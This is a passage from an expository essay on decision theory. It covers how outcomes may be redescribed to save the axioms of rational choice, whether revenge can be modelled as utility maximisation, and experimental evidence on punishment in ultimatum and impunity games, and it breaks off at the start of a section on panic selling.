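We also have to redescribe what the woman who ruined her business partner was choosing. A description of the end state alone leaves out that he cheated her, and she would not have spent a cent to ruin an honest man. Her choices are consistent only if we count the ruin of a cheat and the ruin of an honest man as different outcomes.

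Broome's rule permits this redescription only if it is rational to care whether the man who suffers deserves it. Someone who believes in just deserts will say it is, but someone who thinks all suffering is equally bad will say it isn't, and must then conclude that the woman violates the axioms. They could agree about everything she did and wanted and still disagree about whether she is consistent. In the cake case, they would have to settle whether politeness is a good reason to take a smaller slice, which is an easier question.

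Baccelli and Mongin think the word "rational" in Broome's rule is ambiguous. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it fits with the agent's other beliefs and desires. In a thick sense, those beliefs and desires must themselves be justified. Politeness passes the thin test immediately, but so does revenge, and probably Herb's dislike of Fiat. The thick test could rule out Herb's dislike, but applying it to politeness means asking when politeness is appropriate and what justifies the custom, which decision theorists generally don't study.

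Dreier also objects to Broome's rule because a good reason for a choice may not be the agent's reason. Suppose the guest took the medium slice from the full plate and the small one from the other plate because each was the nearest. Politeness would have justified both choices, but that wasn't why she made them. Dreier would call her inconsistent, because she has no preference between taking a medium slice when a larger one is left and taking a medium slice when it is the largest.

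Under his own rule this is a question of fact, and he proposes to settle it by asking the agent. The woman could easily answer. Baccelli and Mongin accept that this can work for cakes and invitations, but they point out that the theorist must check both whether the agent draws the distinction and whether she ranks the outcomes as he supposes. A guest may know what politeness demands and ignore it. In the Allais case, they think it is pointless to ask someone whether she distinguishes getting nothing in B from getting nothing in D. She might say that she avoided B for fear of regret, but regret can affect a choice in several ways, not all of which involve a separate outcome.

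Pettit's rule rests on the idea that people want things for their properties. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, illustrates this with John, who wants to see a film tonight but would disappoint his mother by going. The same outcome has one property that attracts him and another that repels him. In the cake case, the property the guest wants to avoid is being the largest slice on the plate. In the woman's case, the property she wants might be that a wrongdoer suffers, or that she is the one who makes him suffer. The rule forbids us to distinguish his ruin by lawsuit from his ruin by fire if she wants only that he suffers, but requires us to do so if she wants to make him suffer herself.

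Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds anything to Dreier's rule, since the properties an agent desires are her reasons for her preferences, and a theorist looking for those preferences would have to guess at the reasons anyway. That seems right for choices she has already made, but knowing the property also helps us predict choices she hasn't yet faced, such as what she would do about a fire that nobody has asked her about. If they had to choose, Baccelli and Mongin would take Dreier's rule and use Broome's only as a stand-in where evidence about the agent is hard to get and her reason is obvious, as it is with the cocaine.

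### Can a demand for consistency stand alone?

Broome thinks his rule is unavoidable, and uses Maurice to argue for it. His opponents are followers of David Hume, who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean holds that no preference or combination of preferences can be irrational. A moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational on its own, but that some combinations are, such as preferences that run in a circle. Most decision theorists are moderate Humeans, because their axioms allow any single preference but rule out some combinations.

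Suppose a moderate Humean tells Herb that his circular preferences are irrational. Herb answers that a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault and a Fiat when the alternative is a Volkswagen are different outcomes. She can insist that they are the same outcome, or accept that they differ but require him to be indifferent between them. Either reply implies that preferring one to the other would be irrational, and a Humean can't say that of any single preference. But if she accepts Herb's answer, she must accept the same answer from everyone else with circular preferences, and transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices. Broome concludes that she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

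His own position allows Maurice's circle if it really would be cowardly to stay at home, and rejects Herb's. But it requires judging every reason an agent could offer. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after turning down a trip to them. It is hard to say whether feeling silly is a good enough reason and, if it is, why Herb's hatred is not.

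Dreier tries to defend the moderate Humean by appealing to preferences that nobody could act on. Maurice's new ranking puts "home, without cowardice" above Rome, and Rome above the mountains. By transitivity, he must prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. No one can offer him that choice, because he would be a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay at home. But he can imagine it, and if he finds that he would still rather climb, his preferences are inconsistent even under the finer description. So transitivity still rules out people who make Maurice's choices without having the attitudes that would make sense of them.

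Only those who accept the psychological reading of a utility function can give this reply. On the behavioural reading, a preference that could never affect a choice is not a preference, so Broome's argument stands. Even on the psychological reading, the test may not sort people correctly. Filipović points out that Herb might pass it, since he may well like Fiat next to Renault better than Volkswagen.

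Mamou thinks it can also fail reasonable people. In his example, Mauricette prefers skiing to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to skiing because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because in Rome the thought that she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences form the same circle as Maurice's, but nothing suggests that she would ever prefer home to the mountains. Dreier could answer that in her case we should split Rome instead of home. Mamou replies that agents would then have to work through a great many impossible comparisons before they could call themselves rational.

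Mamou's own answer to Broome is that the argument relies on decision theory for something it was never meant to do. When a textbook describes bets on the colour of a ball and lists only sums of money as outcomes, it assumes that the agent cares only about money and not, for instance, about how pretty the colours are. Every model of a decision includes such an assumption, which Mamou calls the relevance claim. Maurice can't say both that "home, Rome, mountains" lists everything he cares about and that the list needs two entries for home. His preferences are intransitive and irrational if he gives the short list, but fine if he gives the longer one.

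On this view, a separate theory of representation determines which list is correct, and the moderate Humean takes no position on it. She therefore never has to call a preference irrational. Mamou admits that Broome's argument might succeed at the earlier stage of choosing the list, and Filipović thinks it does. If the theory allows every distinction the agent cares about, Herb can distinguish two kinds of Fiat. If it rules out his distinction, its defenders have to call some preferences irrational, as Broome said somebody would. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes altogether and accept that transitivity binds us only in some areas of life.

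Mamou is right that an agent who has to commit to a list of outcomes can be inconsistent, just as shoppers can violate GARP once we have settled what counts as a bundle. But this doesn't help against somebody who draws up the list after seeing the choices, or against Herb, who would have given us the longer list at the start if we had asked.

### What Baccelli and Mongin require of a redescription

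Baccelli and Mongin think all three rules miss the main problem, because the rules test only whether a redescription is permissible, not whether it explains anything. Their first complaint is that redescriptions save the axioms trivially. Once we redescribe the slices, the contraction property no longer applies to the guest's choices, so she doesn't violate it, but it doesn't explain what she chose either. Baccelli and Mongin want the axiom, together with some of the agent's preferences, to imply the choice that seemed to contradict it.

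Baccelli and Mongin also find redescriptions incomplete and insular. The regret reply is incomplete because it counts regret only if ball 11 is drawn, but someone who takes A will also have regrets if one of the first ten balls is drawn, since B would have paid her 500 million. Redescriptions are insular because their defenders discuss politeness or regret without using the formal theories that economists have built for them. Baccelli and Mongin propose developing each redescription with those theories and seeing whether it still does what its defenders claim.

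For the cake, Baccelli and Mongin use a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, in which a norm forbids certain options in each set and the agent chooses from the rest. The theory is systematic and complete, and it includes a natural counterpart of the contraction property. But the guest satisfies that counterpart only because the norm forbids her the medium slice on the smaller plate, so the condition again doesn't apply. For the tea, Bossert treats "going for tea" as uncertain between tea in a house without cocaine and tea in a house with it. A single ranking then fits both choices, but the contraction property still holds only trivially. Baccelli and Mongin call the result in Sen's cases partly satisfactory.

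The Allais case goes worse. A well-known rule for avoiding regret tells the agent to work out, for each ball, how much better she could have done with the other option, and then to pick the option whose greatest regret is smallest. With our earlier utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, the regrets are:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (against B) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (against A) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
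| C (against D) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| D (against C) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The agent takes A, as Allais wanted, but the same reasoning makes her take C. The rule compares the options ball by ball, so the payment they share on balls 12 to 100 always drops out. "Nothing, with regret" in B no longer differs from plain nothing in D, because in both cases she would have had 100 million if she had chosen the other option. More refined theories of regret give the same result unless they assume a separate draw for each option, in which case they violate the sure-thing principle.

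A disappointed agent instead compares what she got with what the same option might have given her. David Bell's theory measures disappointment by how far the result falls short of the option's average payment. B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing from B than from D. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a disappointment theory can reproduce Allais's pair of choices. They judge each option by its worst result, which on their figures favours C over D, but the conclusion holds if we use averages instead. If any result below the option's average loses 0.05 units of utility, A beats B by 0.900 to 0.856, and D beats C by 0.0550 to 0.0545. But the payment on balls 12 to 100 then affects how disappointing ball 11 is, which the sure-thing principle forbids.

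They present this as a dilemma. If we spell out the redescription in terms of regret, we keep the axiom but can't explain the choices we wanted to explain. Spelling it out in terms of disappointment explains those choices, but we have to give up the axiom.

Mongin and Baccelli attack the regret reply in another way in an earlier paper, *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020). B is equivalent to an 11 per cent chance of entering a second draw, which pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing, and an 89 per cent chance of 100 million. D gives the same 11 per cent chance of entering the same second draw, and otherwise nothing. Someone who loses in the second draw has just missed 500 million, whichever option she chose, and since "bygones are bygones", they see no reason why she should feel worse in one case than in the other. A defender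 could answer that people do dwell on bygones, and that someone who once had a guaranteed fortune within reach will not forget it. But then the defender has to explain how past chances affect present feelings, and is already building the kind of theory that Baccelli and Mongin ask for.

They are most favourable to a redescription of the paradox Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In a simple version, an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second that they think red is less likely.

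The redescription that works here separates uncertainty about what the urn contains from uncertainty about which ball is drawn. Suppose the two unknown balls are equally likely to be black-black, black-yellow, yellow-black or yellow-yellow. A bet on red wins with a chance of 1/3 in every case. A bet on black wins with a chance of 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 or 0, which also averages 1/3. An agent who dislikes not knowing her chances might average their square roots instead of the chances themselves. Red then scores 0.58 and black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80. The theory now yields Ellsberg's choices, and Baccelli and Mongin found no such derivation in the other cases. But this redescribes the states and leaves the outcomes as plain sums of money, and the square roots mean that the agent no longer maximises expected utility in the ordinary sense. Baccelli and Mongin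 advise deciding, in each case, whether to give up the axiom or the claim that the choices are rational, instead of looking for an easy way to avoid that decision.

### Utility over regret and risk

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this choice because he doesn't accept that anybody is redescribing anything. The word "redescribing" suggests that sums of money or slices of cake are the correct outcomes and that all others are substitutes. Economists describe outcomes that way to derive laws of supply and demand. As Schwarz remarks elsewhere, their framework lets you prefer an apple to a banana but doesn't let you care about what is left for someone else. Philosophers usually take an agent's utility function to cover everything she ultimately cares about, including fairness, safety, excitement and regret.

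He also thinks that limits like Broome's lead us to criticise how an agent pursues her desires when the fault, if any, is in the desires themselves. Suppose reason requires us to be indifferent between x and y, but a woman irrationally prefers x, chooses it whenever she can and would pay extra for it. If we may not distinguish x from y, we have to say that she fails to maximise expected utility when she pays, even though she is doing what she should do given what she wants. Similarly, somebody who thinks revenge worthless can criticise the avenger for desiring it without pretending that she pursued it inconsistently.

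Schwarz also has an answer to the complaint that redescriptions are made up case by case. We can adopt one policy for all cases, for example that an outcome is a complete possible world, with everything that would be true if the agent chose the option. He accepts that any behaviour then fits expected utility theory, and thinks it should, since for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave like that. Raiffa and Tversky are therefore right about Schwarz's version of the theory, taken on its own. It connects an agent's goals and beliefs with her actions, but makes no prediction until somebody says what the goals are.

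Schwarz would get predictions by keeping the rule of maximising expected utility and restricting the utility function. He cites Richard Pettigrew, who showed in 2015 how to restate Buchak's theory of risk in this form. Buchak's theory lets an agent give the better outcomes of a gamble less weight than their probability would suggest, and she presents it as an alternative to expected utility theory.

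Suppose a coin toss has a utility of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a cautious agent of the kind Buchak describes values it at ¼ instead of ½. Ordinary expected utility gives the same value if we subtract ¼ from the utility of each outcome for having come from a risky gamble: ½ × ¾ + ½ × (−¼) = ¼. Buchak's theory uses a single function to weight probabilities in all gambles, and that function fixes the deduction for each one. The restated theory therefore makes the same predictions as hers and can be wrong in the same cases. The deduction would explain nothing if we could choose it separately for every gamble.

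Bell's theory of disappointment can take this form too, which makes the dilemma about Allais look less serious. When we averaged the results with 0.05 taken off for disappointment, we were already calculating the expected utility of outcomes such as "nothing, from an option that pays 139 million on average". The sure-thing principle fails for sums of money but not for these richer outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin could still object that it holds only trivially. But the same disappointment function has to fit the agent's choices in every lottery, so her other choices could show that the function is wrong.

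Mongin and Baccelli think it would be "utterly unpractical" to develop theories of regret or disappointment using such outcomes. They think feelings belong in the evaluation of a sum of money, not in the description of what the agent gets. Schwarz allows that they may be right about some applications. An economist who wants to predict how people will bet may well find it simpler to keep sums of money as outcomes and change the rule for evaluating gambles.

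## Is revenge a goal like any other?

The earlier sections assumed that the woman wanted her partner's ruin and that its utility to her outweighed that of her savings. The philosopher Jon Elster thinks much revenge doesn't fit this description. In his view, people who take revenge under a code of honour aren't trying to bring about any outcome. A utility function could still summarise what they do, but it wouldn't correctly explain why they do it.

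### Acting on a code of honour

In *The Cement of Society* (1989) and the essay *Norms of Revenge* (1990), Elster contrasts rational action with following a norm of revenge. Rational people do X to get Y, so they have no reason to do X once they stop wanting Y or learn that X won't produce it. A norm of revenge requires a man to kill anyone who has murdered his brother. It specifies a past event and an act, but no result that the act should achieve. The man acts because of the offence, not in the hope of future gain.

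If an avenger is following a code, he should behave differently from somebody pursuing a goal. Suppose the murderer dies of a fever before the avenger reaches him. A man who wanted the murderer dead now has what he wanted, but in many blood feuds the avenger would then have to kill the murderer's brother or son instead. A man with a goal would also give it up if it required too great a sacrifice, but the code sets no limit on what the avenger must sacrifice.

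A defender of utility can reply that the outcome the avenger wants is "our family has avenged the killing". The limits on redescription in the last section might well permit this, since he does care whether his family has avenged it. But a utility function also has to reflect how much he would give up for that outcome. If he would sacrifice everything else for the slightest chance of it, he violates the continuity axiom, and no ordinary utility function can represent his preferences.

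Elster discusses several attempts to reduce norms like this one to more familiar motives. One is that people take revenge because they fear what will happen if they don't. In nineteenth-century Corsica, a man who left a murdered relative unavenged could expect his neighbours' contempt. Elster answers that people obey some norms even when nobody would find out if they broke them. He also asks why the neighbours shun the man, since doing so can mean losing a customer or a friend. If they do it for fear of being shunned themselves, others must be ready to shun anyone who doesn't join in, and such chains of punishment soon end. Some people must therefore enforce the norm without expecting to gain by it.

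The first of these answers is weaker for revenge than for promises or honesty. Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, counts norms of revenge as social norms, which he says influence people only when others can see what they do. This does not affect his question about the neighbours.

Another way to reduce revenge to self-interest is to treat talk of honour as a disguise. A family that wants its neighbour's pasture, for example, may use an old insult as a pretext for taking it. Elster accepts that people use norms in this way, but points out that the pretext works only if others take the norm seriously, so not everyone can be pretending.

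The most promising way to recast revenge as maximising utility is to treat it as a threat. If people believe that a man will avenge any offence, whatever the consequences for himself, they will avoid offending him. Elster agrees that this can be a great advantage. But the advantage comes from others' belief that he will take revenge. Once somebody has killed his brother, the threat has failed, and carrying it out won't bring the brother back. It may still protect his other relatives, and Gould, in *Revenge as Sanction and Solidarity Display*, uses Corsican court records to examine whether vengeance there was a purposeful sanction against aggression by other groups. It is hard to tell from a feud whether people killed to deter others or because the code demanded it, since either kind of killing would have warned the victim's relatives.

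### A formula for disliking inequality

Economists have tried to write motives of this kind into the utility function. The best-known attempt is by Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. They assume that some people dislike having less than others and, to a smaller extent, dislike having more. For two people i and j with monetary payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, the utility of i is

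Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The weight α measures how much i minds being behind, and β how much i minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt require that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A selfish person has α = β = 0. With more than two people, the formula averages the gaps between i and each of the others.

They apply it to the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, who can accept the split or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive offer. Suppose the sum is 100 dollars and the offer is 20. The responder would then be 60 behind, so accepting is worth

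20 − 60α,

and refusing is worth 0, because both would have nothing. She refuses if α is greater than ⅓. With α = ¾ she would refuse anything below 30, and no responder, however large her α, would refuse 50 or more.

The formula implies that a person who is behind will give up a dollar if the other person loses more than (1 + α)/α dollars as a result. For α = ⅓ that threshold is 4 dollars, the same rate as in our example, where the responder gives up 20 to take away 80. Unlike the man under a code of honour, this person has a limit to her willingness to punish.

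In experiments, responders in the ultimatum game also react to how much money they would lose by refusing. Fehr and Schmidt report that responders often refuse low offers, but less often as the offer rises. In the studies they collected, 71 per cent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent gave less than 20 per cent. Proposers still made few low offers in an Indonesian experiment where the sum to be divided was worth three months' income.

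The formula can also be proved wrong, because the same weights have to fit other games. In one of these, nine proposers make offers at once and a single responder can accept the highest. Within about six rounds, proposers in all four countries where researchers ran the game were offering everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their formula predicts this seemingly selfish behaviour for any weights. A losing proposer gets nothing and can't stop the winner and the responder from sharing the money, so he may as well outbid the others. But the formula predicts groups better than individuals, whose choices in one game are often a poor guide to their choices in another.

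The formula leaves out the offence that prompts revenge. It contains only final payoffs, so a responder must treat an offer of 20 from a greedy proposer the same as an 80 to 20 split that a computer chose at random. The woman would have to want to ruin an honest partner who had become richer through luck. She would also have to stop as soon as her partner was no richer than she was, because any further loss to him would lower her utility, so the formula does not describe her if she wants him to end up with nothing.

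### Intentions and disappointed expectations

Matthew Rabin had proposed a theory in 1993 that does include the offence. He assumes that people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who hurt them. Someone's kindness depends on how much he chose to give the other person, compared with what he could have given. It is positive for a generous choice and negative for a mean one. In Rabin's formula, an agent's utility is her own payoff plus

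(the other's kindness, as she sees it) × (1 + her own kindness).

Suppose she rates her partner's kindness as −½. If she treats him well, with a kindness of ½, the extra term is −½ × 1½ = −¾. If she hurts him in return, with a kindness of −½, the term is −½ × ½ = −¼. Retaliating is worth half a unit more to her than kindness, and she will do it if she gives up less than that by doing so. If she rated his kindness as +½, the same calculation would favour treating him well.

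This theory can explain why responders refuse the same split more often when the proposer could have offered half than when every alternative was worse. They are offered 20 in both cases, but the proposer chose to be mean only in the first. The theory can also distinguish a partner who cheated from one who signed a disastrous contract in good faith. To do so, it must include what he believed when he signed, and therefore what the woman believes he believed.

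The framework for such theories came from John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, who in 1989 introduced psychological games, in which payoffs depend on what the players believe as well as on what they do. In one of their examples, a man can send a woman flowers or chocolates. She likes both equally, but he enjoys surprising her. If she is sure he will send flowers, he would rather send chocolates, and vice versa. Her expectations can be correct only if he chooses at random, with equal probability. Only he has a decision to make, and in an ordinary game a lone decision-maker would always have a best choice that involved no randomising.

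So these theories do more than put new numbers into the old formula. In the investor's table, we could write a utility in each cell and work out what he should do. In a psychological game, the utilities depend on what people expect, and what they expect depends on what they will choose, so we have to work out the expectations and the choices together. The independence axiom can also fail. If the man assumes that the woman will see through any plan he makes, he prefers tossing a coin between flowers and chocolates to sending either for certain. No utilities for flowers and chocolates allow that, because the expected utility of a coin toss always lies between the utilities of its two outcomes. We could restore the axiom by making "flowers, as a surprise" a separate outcome, but he can't simply choose that outcome, since it depends on her state of mind.

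Pierpaolo Battigalli, Martin Dufwenberg and Alec Smith use the same framework to model anger. In the simplest version of their theory, a person is frustrated if the best she can still get is less than she had expected at the start, and the amount of the shortfall measures her frustration. She then scores each option by

her own money − θ × her frustration × the other person's money,

where θ is her proneness to anger.

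Suppose a responder with θ = 0.02 expects to leave with 40 dollars and is offered 20. The offer is 20 dollars less than she expected, so accepting scores 20 − 0.02 × 20 × 80 = −12. Refusing scores 0, so she refuses. If she had expected only 22 dollars, accepting would score 20 − 0.02 × 2 × 80 = 16.8, and she would accept. The offer, her options and the proposer's intentions can be identical in both cases. A utility function over the payoffs can't reproduce both choices, because only her prior expectation differs.

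This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. If we infer a person's expectations from her refusal, we can explain any refusal by supposing that she expected more. We can test the theory only if we measure expectations separately or change them ourselves. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* takes this approach, comparing Fehr and Schmidt's formula with a model in which people react to offers that fall short of what they expected.

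Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter and that it would be better to model them. They left intentions out of their model because psychological games are much harder to work with, and because Rabin's theory covers only two players who each choose once, which excludes markets and larger groups.

### Punishing strangers

Under these theories, the woman had several possible aims: equality, paying back a hostile intention, or taking her anger out on the person in front of her. She might also have wanted to discourage other cheats, make sure her partner knew what he had done, or feel better. Her campaign served nearly all of these aims, so we can't tell from it which she had. Experimenters can design situations in which the aims would lead to different choices.

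In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) had students play an investment game in groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money and could keep them or put them into a common project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group gained from each investment but the investor lost money. In some rounds, students then learned what the others had invested and could punish them, paying one unit to take three from somebody else. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice, which removed any prospect of future gain from punishing.

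A student who wanted only money would never punish, because she would not benefit if the person she punished behaved better later. More than eight in ten students punished somebody at least once, mostly people who had invested less than average. Investment rose over the rounds when students could punish and fell when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter concluded that people punish because they feel angry with those who don't contribute. Elster considers experiments like this conclusive evidence that people have motives besides self-interest, because the students were anonymous and could not build a reputation.

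A dislike of inequality explains this punishment only if the punisher expects others to punish too. Suppose three students invest everything and the fourth invests nothing. The three end up with 24 units each and the fourth with 44. If one of the three spends a unit on punishment, she has 23 and the fourth has 41. She is now two units closer to the fourth student but one unit behind each of the other two investors. Her total shortfall is unchanged, so by Fehr and Schmidt's formula she is one unit worse off, whatever her α. If she expects the other two to punish, joining them keeps her from being ahead of them and brings the fourth student closer to her. By the formula, this is worthwhile if α + β is greater than 1½.

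Intentions don't fully explain punishment either. Elster discusses an experiment by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher in which an onlooker could pay to punish players of the prisoner's dilemma. Onlookers took about 10 points from a player who defected while the other cooperated, but very little from a defector whose partner also defected. In both cases, the defector chose without knowing what the other player would do, so the intention could have been the same. The onlookers seem to have responded to the result, or to have blamed the defector for the other player's choice. But in another experiment Elster cites, when people failed to return a favour for reasons outside their control, players did not punish them.

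The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment might also have hoped to improve the behaviour of the people they punished, for the benefit of whoever met them next. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, tested this by letting people pay for a punishment that its target would never find out about. Such a punishment takes money from the offender but can't teach him anything. Victims still used it often, and so did onlookers who hadn't been wronged. This counts against deterrence as the only aim, and against the idea, common in fiction, that revenge is worthless unless the offender knows about it.

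Crockett and colleagues also asked people about their motives. Those who said they wanted to deter others did punish more when punishment could deter. But whether people said they wanted retribution did not predict how much hidden punishment they used. Dreier's proposal, discussed in the last section, was to find out which outcomes an agent distinguishes by asking her. This finding is a problem for that proposal, because she may sincerely say that she isn't vindictive and still pay to hurt somebody in secret.

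### Refusals that cost the proposer nothing

Punishment made the offender poorer in all these experiments, but it doesn't in an impunity game, where the responder can refuse her share as in the ultimatum game but the proposer keeps his either way. Suppose he offers 20 out of 100. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, her utility is 20 − 60α if she accepts. If she refuses, she has nothing and he still has 80, so her utility is −80α. Accepting is better by 20 + 20α, so the more she dislikes being behind, the stronger her reason to accept.

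By varying who learns of the refusal, experimenters can separate several further aims. The table shows what somebody who holds each of them strongly enough would do with a low offer:

| Aim | Ultimatum game | Proposer keeps his share but is told | Only the experimenter knows | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Equality, or the proposer's loss | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
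| Letting the proposer know | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Looking principled to others | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Having no part in an unfair deal | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found that 60 to 70 per cent of responders refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and 30 to 40 per cent did so in the impunity game. About as many refused in a private version of the impunity game, in which the proposer never learned of the refusal. Those who refused in private gave up money without reducing inequality, hurting the proposer or sending him a message. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that anger or moral disgust can make people disregard the immediate consequences of their actions.

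Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, noticed that the experimenters could still have known who refused. Responders had handed their envelopes to an experimenter or entered their choices on a computer, so they might have wanted to look principled. Ma and colleagues gave students at a university in Hefei envelopes with real money and, supposedly, another student's offer. The students opened them one at a time in a cubicle, took the money or left it, sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. For some of them, an experimenter stood in the cubicle and watched. When the offer was 2 yuan out of 10, they refused it at these rates:

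| | Proposer will be told | Proposer won't be told |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59% | 58% |
| Alone in the cubicle | 53% | 31% |

When the proposer would not find out, being watched made a large difference to how many people refused, so concern for reputation may explain part of what Yamagishi and colleagues had observed. But almost a third still refused when nobody would ever know, and only the last aim in the table above can explain that.

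I would not put all of that third down to anger, however, because of another result in the same experiment.

The students also stamped a sheet to show which of nine possible splits they would refuse, without being paid for these answers. Among those who were alone and whose proposer would not be told, 36 per cent refused 2 yuan out of 10, but 24 per cent also refused 8 out of 10. Anger at a low offer cannot explain refusing the larger share. Some students may have disliked any unequal split, disliked taking the experimenters' money, or answered carelessly.

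Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) got a very different result in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*. Participants played 24 ultimatum games and 24 impunity games with changing partners. Proposers could offer an equal split or keep 80 per cent. They didn't know which game they were playing, so low offers were equally common in both. Proposers learned only their total earnings at the end, so responders could not send them a message by refusing. Responders refused 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 per cent in the impunity game.

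Yet responders reported more anger in the impunity game, perhaps because they could do nothing to the proposer. Buskens and colleagues also measured the activity of responders' frowning muscles. Unfair offers made responders frown, but frowning did not predict refusal. If responders refused offers in order to relieve their anger, they should have refused most often in the impunity game, which made them angriest.

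It isn't clear why so few people refused here and so many in Hefei. Buskens and colleagues think that invented offers, like those Ma and colleagues used, may make people doubt that their decisions affect anybody. Or somebody who will turn down 2 yuan once, on principle, may not do it two dozen times. But in all the experiments people refused more often when refusal cost the proposer money, and *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports the same for splits of 50 yuan. So the proposer's loss, or the equality it brings, matters to many responders, and a smaller and much less certain number would refuse even if the proposer lost nothing.

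Some responders also refuse an offer because they have no other way to complain. In *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, Xiao and Houser (2005) compared ultimatum games with and without the option for responders to send the proposer a message about their feelings. Responders refused unfair offers less often when they could write. An angry note doesn't cost the proposer anything, so responders who were satisfied with one can't have wanted only to make the proposer lose money.

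### Does revenge bring relief?

One could still say that the woman was maximising her own peace of mind. Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert tested this idea in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008). Their participants played an investment game in which another player urged everybody to cooperate and then contributed little. Some participants could punish this player, some could not, and a third group only predicted how they would feel.

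People who punished the offending player felt worse afterwards than those who never had the chance, even though people expected punishment to make them feel better. The punishers also kept thinking about the player, while the others moved on.

This counts against the claim that revenge maximises relief, but people may still seek relief through revenge. The woman may want peace of mind and wrongly believe that her partner's ruin will give it to her, just as Sam was wrong about the wasabi. On the psychological reading, she would then be maximising expected utility with a false belief. She should lose interest in revenge if somebody convinced her that it wouldn't help, and if she carried on regardless, she wasn't seeking relief.

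### A disposition that pays and an act that doesn't

Yamagishi and colleagues interpret private refusals as a by-product of commitment. On this view, anger commits people to behaving consistently, which earns them a reputation for refusing unfair treatment, and others then treat them better. The commitment works because it holds even when a particular refusal is pointless.

The same argument applies to the woman. Suppose a partner who cheats her takes 30,000 dollars, and a campaign against him would cost her another 50,000. If potential partners think she would not retaliate, there is a 40 per cent chance that one will cheat her, and her expected loss is 12,000 dollars. If they know she would carry out the campaign, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Her expected loss is then 2 per cent of 80,000, or 1,600 dollars, so she is financially better off being vengeful.

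But once a partner has cheated her anyway, the campaign costs 50,000 dollars and recovers nothing. She would be richer if she dropped it, unless it affects how later partners treat her. Being vengeful pays only because she usually doesn't have to act on it. Potential partners also have to know that she is vengeful. Otherwise, the chance of being cheated stays at 40 per cent and her expected loss rises to 32,000 dollars. With these figures, being vengeful pays only if it reduces that chance to below 15 per cent.

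Fon and Parisi (2002), in *Revenge and Retaliation*, study how a victim's readiness to retaliate affects people who might harm her. They compare retaliation in proportion to the harm with retaliation of a fixed size. If the woman's retaliation is fixed, so that she would ruin a partner for any theft, a partner who has decided to steal has no reason to steal only a little. And if both partners are vengeful and each believes that the other struck first, their readiness to retaliate will ruin them both instead of protecting them.

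The woman's vengeful disposition could be the most profitable one available, and she could even have it for that reason, through evolution or upbringing, without her campaign being an attempt to make money. A defender of decision theory who said that she was maximising her money after all, because such a disposition is profitable, would be confusing the success of the disposition with the aim of the act. When she hired the detectives, she might have wanted his ruin, relief or, as Elster thinks of the man under a code of honour, no outcome at all.

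## Is a panic seller still maximising something?

The investor from the first section sold all his shares after the market fell for three weeks. Like the woman, he may have wanted relief. Or he may have come to expect further losses, in which case he was trying to keep his money and his goal does not need redescribing.

### Panic sales in brokerage records

*When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2021) searched 653,455 accounts, held by 298,556 households at a large American broker, for panic sales between 2003 and 2015. A household counted as a panic seller if its portfolio lost at least 90 per cent of its value within a month and its net sales came to at least half of the portfolio's starting value. The second condition excludes households whose shares only fell in price.

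There were 36,374 such sales. Nine per cent of households made at least one, and four in five of those made only one. In an ordinary month, about one household in a thousand sold this way. In October 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, three in a thousand did, so panic selling was rare even then. People who had rated their investment knowledge as excellent were about twice as common among panic sellers in the worst months as among investors in general.

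After 30.9 per cent of the sales, the household had not returned to the market by the end of 2015, although households that sold late in the period had little time to do so. More than half of the households that returned did so within five months.

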